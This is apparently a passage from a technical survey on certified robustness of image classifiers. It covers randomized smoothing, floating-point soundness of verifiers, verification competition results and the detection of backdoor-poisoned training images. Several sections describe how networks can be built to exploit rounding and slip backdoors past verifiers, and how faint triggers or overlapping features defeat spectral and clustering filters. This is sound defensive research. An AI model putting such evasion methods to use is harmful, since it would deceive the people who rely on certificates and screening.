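If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a false certificate is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.

Take $\sigma = 0.5$ and suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labeled "stop". The observed share is 0.99, the lower bound is about 0.989, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.15. If all 100,000 copies were labeled "stop", the lower bound would be $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$ and the radius would still be only about 1.9. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum to about 2.2.

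Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. In this example, though, lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million takes no extra samples, and the same 99,000 votes give a radius of about 1.14. But no choice of $\alpha$ makes the guarantee deterministic.

The statistics are easy to get wrong in code. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) describes an audit of a released program, AuditVotes, which discarded low-confidence votes and then divided by the number that remained. Suppose it keeps 40,000 of 100,000 votes, and 39,600 of those are for "stop". The program would use a share of 0.99, but the proof requires the share of all copies, and only 39.6% of those were confidently labelled "stop".

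Predicting a label takes far fewer copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 0.15 seconds per image. It abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the label that $g$ assigns, but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the prediction procedure abstains.

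### Limits in high dimensions

ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by $t$ gives an L2 distance of $t\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\,t$. The L2 radius of 1.15 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 0.003, or 0.75/255, which is less than one colour level. Guaranteeing an L-infinity radius of 8/255 this way would take an L2 radius of about 12. Even with unanimous votes, $\sigma$ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

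Other kinds of noise don't remove this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of distributions that draw the noise for each value independently. They considered the $L_p$ norms, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which include L2 and approach L-infinity as $p$ grows. For $p$ above 2 and images with $d$ values, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as

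$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}$$

For L-infinity this is $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same rate as for normal noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allowed any noise distribution in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They showed that certifying an L-infinity radius $\epsilon$ for every base classifier requires the noise variance at 99% of the pixels to grow in proportion to $d\,\epsilon^2$, until the noise obscures the image.

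The limit applies to certificates that must hold for every base classifier, so a certificate that uses more information about the particular classifier could avoid it. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists two such attempts: one reduces the dimension of the images, and the other samples votes under a second noise distribution.

For a fixed $\sigma$, the L2 radius needn't shrink as images get larger, even though the noise gets longer. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that noise with a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ certifies a radius of at most about $4\sigma$. In the example, the noise has length 194 and the radius is below 2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the L2 radius that contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$.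 The limit's other factor is roughly the length of the noise, which grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so the two roughly cancel.

Larger images can also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 and divides the noise by four. If the smaller image is enough to recognise the object, the large image can take four times the noise and get four times the L2 radius. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times larger, the L-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not reduce the L-infinity radius, but it doesn't help it reach 8/255.

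### Removing the noise before classification

A certificate is useful only if the base classifier can classify noisy images correctly, and networks trained on clean photographs mostly can't. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a base network trained without noise, smoothing classified only 0.4% of ImageNet images correctly with a certificate of any size. Training with noise raised this to 56.5%.

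Salman and others avoided retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for this, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model works on images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\; x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;\, \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

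where $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. To use it for smoothing, one finds the step at which $(1 - a_t)/a_t = \sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{a_t}$, runs the denoiser and classifies the result. Diffusion models use a colour scale from −1 to 1, on which noise of 0.5 becomes 1, so the matching step in the example is the one with $a_t = 0.5$.

The denoiser counts as part of the base classifier, so a poor denoiser reduces the votes for the correct class but doesn't invalidate the certificate. Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser for a single step on each noisy copy, although image generation takes hundreds of steps. Using one step was faster and more accurate than using more, perhaps because each further step adds noise and destroys information about the original image.

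At high noise levels, a denoiser can produce a convincing image of the wrong object. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) used the classifier's confidence to identify such images and fine-tuned the classifier only on the others. This improved on earlier denoising methods at every radius while changing about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

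### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Randomized smoothing can use a different noise level for each image instead of a single one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that this is sound if the noise level stays constant throughout the certified region. They use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and certify that choice, and a second to classify the image. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up.

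The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and its second column shows each radius converted into colour levels per value. DRT, a 2021 method by Yang and others, trains its base classifiers specially for smoothing. Its figures come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

| L2 radius | L-infinity equivalent | Cohen and colleagues | DRT | Carlini and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
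| 0.5 | 0.33 levels | 49 | 46.8 | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 levels | 37 | 44.4 | 54.3 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 levels | 29 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.31 levels | 19 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 17.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.97 levels | 12 | 23.4 | 13.1 | not reported |

Only the last column describes a single classifier. The others use the best noise level for each radius, so an owner who has to pick one level can't get all the results in a column. In Sun and colleagues' tests of Carlini's method, noise of 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, because using 10,000 samples per image caps the radius at 1.6 for that noise level. Noise of 1.0 certified 24.0% at radius 2.0 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so gaps of one or two percentage points between columns could be due to chance.

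The records are probably somewhat higher than the table shows. Lei, Berner and colleagues report gains over Carlini and colleagues of 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at larger radii in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). DRT and Carlini's method had both already exceeded the 32.7% at radius 1.5 that *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents as better than every method in its comparison.

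Smoothing certifies far more images than deterministic methods at this scale. At radius 1.0, diffusion denoising certifies 54.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take far less computation.

### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. At that rate, certifying the usual 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). Methods that denoise in many steps are even slower. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for a single image with one such method, DensePure, using 10,000 samples. They trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass, which reduced the computation needed for certification by a factor of 85 on average compared with diffusion-based methods.

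Their approach and more efficient sampling both keep the full guarantee. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a method by Voracek with better confidence bounds cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 seconds to 24.9, while the share of images certified at radius 1.0 fell from 34.6% to 34.2%. Some faster methods from 2026 give up part of the guarantee.

#### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues' own method takes 10.8 seconds per image. It runs the network only once and approximates the effect of noise on the network's internal features with a linear function. This gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores, which the method converts into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. It then draws its 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and applies the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

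That confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that the conversion error is small when the scores vary little, but their limit on that error contains an unspecified constant, and the algorithm doesn't reduce the radius to allow for the error. The theorem doesn't cover the linear approximation.

Their results suggest that these errors are large. For networks trained without noise, sampling real votes certified the correct label for 0.4% of ImageNet images, while the new method produced certificates for 67.0%. With 100,000 votes per image, ordinary sampling would have found nearly every correct majority, so most of the new method's certificates can't be true of the smoothed classifier. They are better understood as quick estimates than as certificates, the term Lin and colleagues use.

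#### Marginal guarantees

Standard smoothing limits the probability of error for each image separately. A *marginal* guarantee limits only the average error rate over many images.

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from a single pass over the image. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out images to set a safety offset, which they subtract from every later prediction. On four datasets, the largest of them Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary sampling. However, the main experiments allowed a 25% error probability for both methods, compared with the usual 0.1%. Preparing the surrogate also takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

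The guarantee requires the images seen in deployment to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. An image that an attacker has altered does not meet this condition. For most clean images, the method shows that the smoothed classifier would give nearby images the same label, but there is no proof that the surrogate would give the altered image that label.

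In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) require exchangeability only for the clean image, before the attack. Their "proxy" is a test that needs little compute, such as whether the classifier's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on clean images, with a margin for attacks that follows from the smoothing formula. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, for example, an attack of L2 size 0.14 can raise an error rate of 2.7% to at most 5%.

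On ImageNet, with the same noise and radius and a 5% limit, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The proxy accepted 56.1% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full procedure on the images the proxy did not accept raised the share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

The 5% limit applies to all images, including those the proxy refuses. If it approves 56 of every 100 images and 5 of those approvals are wrong, the error rate among approved images is about 9%. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can lead to a rate above 5%. The limit does not apply to each class separately. If stop signs made up 4% of the images, the proxy could wrongly approve every attacked stop sign and still satisfy the guarantee.

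## Why a network proved robust can still fail in use

A robustness certificate proves a property of a network computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed classifier rounds its numbers, so the proof may not hold for it. The program that produces the certificate may also have bugs. Even a correct certificate covers only the inputs in its specification.

### Rounding

Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is therefore 0 if the chip works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. GPUs, CPUs and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can define several slightly different classifiers.

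Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny. When a neuron adds up 12,288 products, rounding shifts the total by at most about 0.07% of the sum of their absolute values, and usually by far less. This can change a label only if the margin is very close to zero, but an attacker can look for images with margins that small. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for images that an exact verifier could only just prove robust. Within the certified radius of those images, they found others that the running network misclassified.

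In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed the network itself to exploit rounding. Its actual robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier computed. The same method let them add a backdoor to any network without the verifier detecting it. Very small changes to the weights disabled this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

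A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. DeepPoly has done this from the start. Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of thirteen tools, of which only PyRAT is described as sound under floating-point arithmetic, and only when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can use 64-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't bound them.

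Rounding outwards guarantees that the bounds contain the network's real-number output, but the user needs bounds on the output of the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the first does not guarantee the second. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations in use and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Covering every order of operations that the hardware might use would take far more computation. Owners who trained their own network can largely avoid the problem by accepting a proof only if the margin is well above the possible rounding error. This helps less when the network comes from a stranger, who may have chosen the weights to make rounding errors large.

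### Wrong answers from verifiers

The 2026 verification competition penalised eight tools for a total of 1,135 answers.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmark with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Sheared digits (7) |
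| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. A false proof is dangerous because somebody may rely on it, whereas a bad counterexample is only a false alarm. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The penalty for α,β-CROWN was almost certainly for a bad counterexample too, because the organisers can mark a proof as false only if some tool has a valid counterexample, and no tool had one for this instance.

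The organisers also made the check on counterexamples stricter. In earlier years an input could lie slightly outside the permitted region and still count, so one tool could prove a property and another "disprove" it, with both correct under the rules. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points in borderline cases. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the standard program also rounds, so its result in such cases is reproducible but may not hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

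#### Benchmarks with known answers

For most competition problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof looks the same as a true one. Some researchers therefore construct problems whose answers they know.

The competition's 3-SAT networks are one example, and SoundnessBench is another. Its networks contain counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. Of its 60 instances in 2026, tools proved 14 and found valid counterexamples for 45. SuperSimple, which searches with projected gradient descent, found none of the 45, so the hiding works. α,β-CROWN found all 45 and Vibecheck found 39. NeuralSAT found 13 but also gave eight penalised answers.

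Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built 225 problems where the network is robust by design. One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same total $s$ plus different constants $b > c$. Every rival class scores 0, and the correct class scores a positive constant $\Gamma$ plus the average over all pairs of

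$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c)$$

A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so each difference is at least zero and the margin is at least $\Gamma$ for every possible image. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately can't establish this. If $s$ ranges from −1 to 1, with $b = 0.1$ and $c = -0.1$, interval bounds allow a difference as low as −0.9. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 46 problems of this kind, and the best one proved 36.

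Several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples for some of the robust networks. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances. In one construction, the radius was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input. The margin is then positive but so small that a tool that tolerates tiny violations reports a counterexample.

The 225 problems cannot expose a false proof, because on a robust network every claimed proof has the right conclusion. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof only when they separately tested networks at a radius slightly larger than the exact distance. A counterexample is specified as a list of alternatives, such as "speed limit beats stop, or yield beats stop", and an input that satisfies any one of them disproves robustness. One popular verifier, which they don't name, checked the alternatives in turn but appeared to keep only the last result.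 If a stop sign could be misclassified as a speed limit but not as the last class on the list, the verifier reported the network as robust. The bug affected only one optional routine, and the developers have since fixed it.

The known answers aren't all equally certain. For 31 of the 225 problems, they depend on an optimisation program's calculation of the exact distance. For another 22, which use polynomial networks, the researchers searched for a counterexample from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if they found none, which is evidence of robustness but not a proof.

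#### The vision-transformer scores

The competition's vision-transformer benchmark shows why known answers matter. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and their operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark uses two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 1/255, and gives tools 100 seconds per image. The organisers credited a tool called ACT with proofs for all 200 images, α,β-CROWN with 123, Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. No tool reported a valid counterexample.

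The benchmark's designers ran a strong attack with 1,000 random restarts on each image and removed the images where it succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers could have penalised a false proof only if a competitor had found a counterexample that this attack missed. ACT's 77 extra proofs may reflect a much better method for transformers, or some of them may be false. ACT's result also affects the ranking, because each benchmark is scored relative to the best tool on it. It accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of a perfect total.

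ACT guards against bugs in a way that other tools could copy. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it has computed. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but passing the test doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

### Proofs that others can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too, by writing down the cases it considered and the inequalities it combined in each. For the one-pixel example $m = 0.6 - p + 2q$, with $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, the whole proof is

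$$\begin{aligned} p \text{ off:}\quad & p = 0,\; q \ge 0 &&\Rightarrow\; m \ge 0.6 \\ p \text{ on:}\quad & p = x,\; q \ge 0,\; q \ge x - 0.5 &&\Rightarrow\; m \ge 0.6 - x + 0 + (x - 0.5) = 0.1 \end{aligned}$$

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and adds up the inequalities using the weights it was given. It doesn't need to search for slopes or choose which neuron to split, so it can be a much simpler program than the verifier, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, with little extra running time on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

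A proof grows with the number of cases it covers. If β-CROWN splits a property into 510,000 cases, the proof needs 510,000 entries, each with weights for many neurons, and calculating with exact fractions is slow. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, though its organisers name them as a longer-term goal. Checking proofs would settle questions like the one about the vision transformers. It would not remove the gap between a network defined over real numbers and the deployed version, unless the proof also described the rounding. *TorchLean* makes that possible by defining 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

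#### Formally verified certifiers

Another remedy is to prove once that the certifying program is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, with a program written in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code. The paper also shows that earlier programs of this kind were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit.

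One cause is power iteration, the usual method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant. It repeatedly applies the layer to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector can stretch by more than the true constant, so the estimate approaches it from below, and an estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. If the stop-sign classifier with a margin of 1.8 had a constant of 1.05 instead of the assumed 1, its certified L2 radius would be 1.21, not 1.27.

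However, the guarantee covers only one simple method. Nobody has yet proved that a verifier as complicated as α,β-CROWN is correct, and its developers change it every year. Checking each proof is easier than verifying such a program again after every change.

#### Certificates for secret networks

A company may want to show customers that its classifier is robust without revealing the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a calculation had a certain result while keeping its inputs secret. The company can use one to show that its network passed a certification algorithm.

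*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a soundness gap in earlier systems of this kind. Those systems run algorithms designed for real numbers in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and is less precise than floating point. If a system keeps 16 binary digits after the point, each rounded weight can be off by 1/131,072, and a neuron's weighted sum of 12,288 pixel values between 0 and 1 can be off by as much as 0.09. An image with a smaller margin than that could get a false certificate.

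Azkaban avoids this with interval bounds that remain sound in the cryptography's arithmetic, including special procedures for sums of products and for division. It handles fully connected and convolutional networks. It also proves individual fairness, another property of classifiers, up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system. Das and colleagues describe Azkaban as the first zero-knowledge method to certify robustness.

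The main drawback is that interval bounds are useful only for networks trained to be verified with them, and that training lowers accuracy. A customer also needs assurance that the company that certified a network is running that same network.

### What the specification leaves out

A verifier proves only the property in its specification file, which may be weaker than it sounds. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the property holds if at least one of the network's boxes still finds the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images, but a detector could satisfy the property and also report a second object that isn't there. Tools can also misread a specification. Until 2026, the competition's file format had no well-defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. The new version has a formal grammar.

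For image classifiers, the specification is usually a norm ball around a test image, and some ordinary changes fall outside it. If a black-and-white edge runs down the full height of a 64-by-64 image, moving the image sideways by one pixel changes 192 colour values from one extreme to the other. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is 13.9, far beyond the respective radii of 8/255 and 3 in the certificates discussed so far.

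#### Patches

A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount. A verifier could let all the pixels under the sticker take any value, but it would need a separate proof for each position of the sticker. A 5-by-5-pixel sticker has 3,600 possible positions in a 64-by-64-pixel image.

Levine and Feizi covered all patch positions at once in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, from 2020. Their classifier labels each narrow vertical band of an image separately, and each label counts as one vote. A 32-by-32 image with bands 4 pixels wide gives 32 votes, because the bands wrap around at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ bands. It can switch each of those votes from the winner to a rival, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 16 votes. The guarantee is deterministic and holds whatever is printed on the patch. On CIFAR-10,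 they certified about 57.6% of images against any 5-by-5 patch, with an ordinary accuracy of about 83.8%.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, no patch up to the assumed maximum size can change the result. The method certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% accuracy on unpatched images. These figures are much higher than those for small changes to every pixel, because a patch leaves most of the image intact. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger patches, and it usually covers only a single patch.

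#### Brightness, rotation and camera movement

When a change depends on a single number, such as how much brighter the image gets, randomized smoothing can add noise to that number instead of to every pixel. If the classifier votes over copies with random brightness changes of standard deviation 0.1, a vote share of 0.989 certifies every brightness change up to $0.1 \times 2.29 = 0.229$, or 58 colour levels on all pixels at once (ignoring values that reach pure black or white). With independent noise on every pixel, the same vote share guaranteed less than one level on an ImageNet photograph.

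This works because two brightness changes combine into another brightness change. Rotations don't combine exactly, because each one blurs the image slightly and cuts off the corners. *TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) samples many angles and bounds the error between them, which gave certificates for rotations on ImageNet.

Exact verifiers can handle camera movement by converting it into a box of pixel values. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional model of a room to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the camera moves. The box also contains many images that no camera position would produce, and it grows quickly with the movement, so the benchmark allows only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers that distance in 10 microseconds. A longer movement can be split into small steps, but one centimetre along a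 single axis would take 500 separate proofs.

#### Learned distortions and new places

No formula describes all the ways a sign can look in fog, but researchers can train a second network to generate such images and verify the two networks together. In the competition's shear benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers that describes the distortion, and the verifier allows that list to vary within a ball. Even SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, proved 53 of the 64 robust cases. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from lists in that ball, but real distortions may look different, and no verifier can check how well the generator imitates them.

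Certified accuracy on a test set is a good estimate for new images only if they come from the same source. For example, the largest of the competition's road-sign networks classifies 96.45% of German signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though its developers left out Belgian and Chinese signs of kinds that don't exist in the German data. Its certified accuracy on those Chinese signs therefore can't exceed 81.50% at any radius.

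## How anomalous training images are detected

A verifier can certify a backdoored network as easily as a clean one, so the owner has to examine the training data separately. Screening usually starts with training a trial model on the suspect data.

### What makes a planted image anomalous

In the BadNets attack, a planted image shows a stop sign with a yellow square and has the label "speed limit". Its pixels are unusual because few clean images contain the square, and its label doesn't match the sign. Its *features*, the numbers that a late layer of a trained network computes from the image, also differ from those of real speed-limit signs. It also has an unusual effect on training, since the network would not learn the backdoor without such images. Other attacks use faint triggers or correct labels, so a detector that relies on only one of these properties will miss some attacks.

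Poisoned images are easier to detect from a trained network's features than from raw pixels. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) grouped similar images to separate poisoned from clean handwritten digits in a dataset that was 10% poisoned. Grouping by raw pixels sorted 58.6% of the images correctly, while grouping by a trained network's features sorted 99.97% correctly. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. Most detectors therefore train a network on the suspect data and look in its features for traces of the backdoor it learned.

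### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filter averages all examples with the same label $y$ to get a centre $\mu_y$, and scores each example by its distance from that centre:

$$s(x, y) = \|x - \mu_y\|_2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores, for instance the top 5% of each class, and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found this filter essential against attacks that lower overall accuracy, because without it an attacker can place examples arbitrarily far away and shift the classifier as much as they like. They also tested a second filter, which measures distance only along the line between two class centres. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 1% poison, one attack raised a linear classifier's test error from 0.7% to 4% without the second filter, but hardly at all with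 it.

Backdoors are harder to find this way. Suppose clean images have 100 features, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger shifts the features by 4 in one direction. Clean images then lie about 10 from the centre, give or take 0.7, and planted ones about 10.8, so the two groups overlap heavily. The planted images are four standard deviations from the centre along the direction of the shift, but the defender doesn't know that direction.

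### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. The inputs are the suspect dataset and an upper limit $\epsilon$ on the number of planted images in a class (here $\epsilon$ is a count, not a perturbation radius). After training a network, the method takes the features $R(x_i)$ of all images with one label, subtracts their mean $\bar R$, and computes the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix. Each image gets the score

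$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The method removes the $1.5\,\epsilon$ images with the highest scores, repeats this for every label, and retrains from scratch.

In the example, if planted images make up 10% of the class, the variance along the shift is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 4^2 = 2.44$, compared with 1 in every other direction, so $v$ points along the shift. If they make up 1%, the variance is only 1.16, and any natural difference with a larger variance, such as that between day and night photos, would determine $v$ instead.

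Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, with single pixels or small shapes as triggers. In their main experiments, one round of removal left at most 57 planted images and often none. After retraining, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label about as often as a network trained on clean data did. However, with the limit on planted images set at 250, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

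The filter also works only when the planted images' features are clearly separate from those of the clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a class of 800 images, 100 of them planted, in which the two groups' features overlapped. Even when the search was limited to the class known to contain the planted images, the filter found none of them for most pairs of classes.

The filter can also fail when there are too many planted images. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measured how often a random planted image in CIFAR-10 scored above a random honest one, where 50% is chance. This happened 93.4% of the time with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned, 81.1% with 5%, and 54.5% with 10%, although the backdoor worked at all three rates. Tamang does not explain this failure, but it may follow from the formula. All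 the planted images had the same label, so at the highest rate they made up half of that class. The mean then lies midway between the two groups, and squaring the projections gives both groups the same scores.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method starts by training a network on the suspect data. It then takes the last hidden layer's outputs for each image, sorts them by the image's label, and reduces each image's outputs to ten numbers. Finally, it divides each class into two groups using k-means, a standard algorithm that splits points into a chosen number of clusters.

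K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has planted images, so the method needs a way to tell whether one of them contains planted images. A small cluster is suspicious because, in Chen and colleagues' experiments, classes without planted images split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. The test that worked best takes more computation, because it trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then uses that network to label the removed images. The new network should label most genuine speed-limit signs as speed limits, and most stop signs planted in that class as stop signs.

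On US road signs with a Post-it note as the trigger, clustering perfectly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones at poison rates of 15% and 33%. It worked equally well when the attacker targeted warning signs, a varied class that includes pedestrian crossings and traffic lights. These rates are high, but the researchers could not install the backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the target class.

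When a class is varied and the planted images lie close to the clean ones, k-means may split the class along its natural subgroups. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports false alarm rates close to 50% against many attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a variant that replaces k-means with a mixture model, which determines the number of clusters automatically.

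Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. This rule found 91.6% of the planted CIFAR-10 images at a poison rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%. At 10% it flagged nothing in any of five runs, presumably because the smaller cluster held more than 35% of the target class. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, it flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in two of five runs and none in the other three. On small chest X-rays, the same rule found over 99% of the planted images at every poison rate and flagged no images in clean data.

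The poisoned share of the target class therefore matters more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. In a road-sign dataset with 43 classes, an attacker who targets a class with 100 clean images needs to add only 100 poisoned ones to make up half the class.

### Loss and influence

A loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples it fits worst. This catches many labelling mistakes, since a stop sign labelled "yield" conflicts with the labels on the other stop signs. But a backdoor is easy to fit because the trigger predicts the label perfectly, and Koh and colleagues showed that other kinds of poison can also have a low loss.

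Confusion Training detects poisoned images by adding trusted images with deliberately wrong labels during training. These labels make it hard for the network to fit clean images, but it still fits the poisoned ones, so the method flags the images that remain easy to fit.

*Influence functions* estimate what would happen to the test loss if the owner removed one of the $n$ training examples, without retraining:

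$$\text{change in test loss} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\; g^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the test images, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large negative value means the example is harmful. However, the owner's test images don't contain the trigger, so removing a planted image barely changes the test loss. For this reason, Tran et al. and Chen et al. both reject influence-type tests for backdoors.

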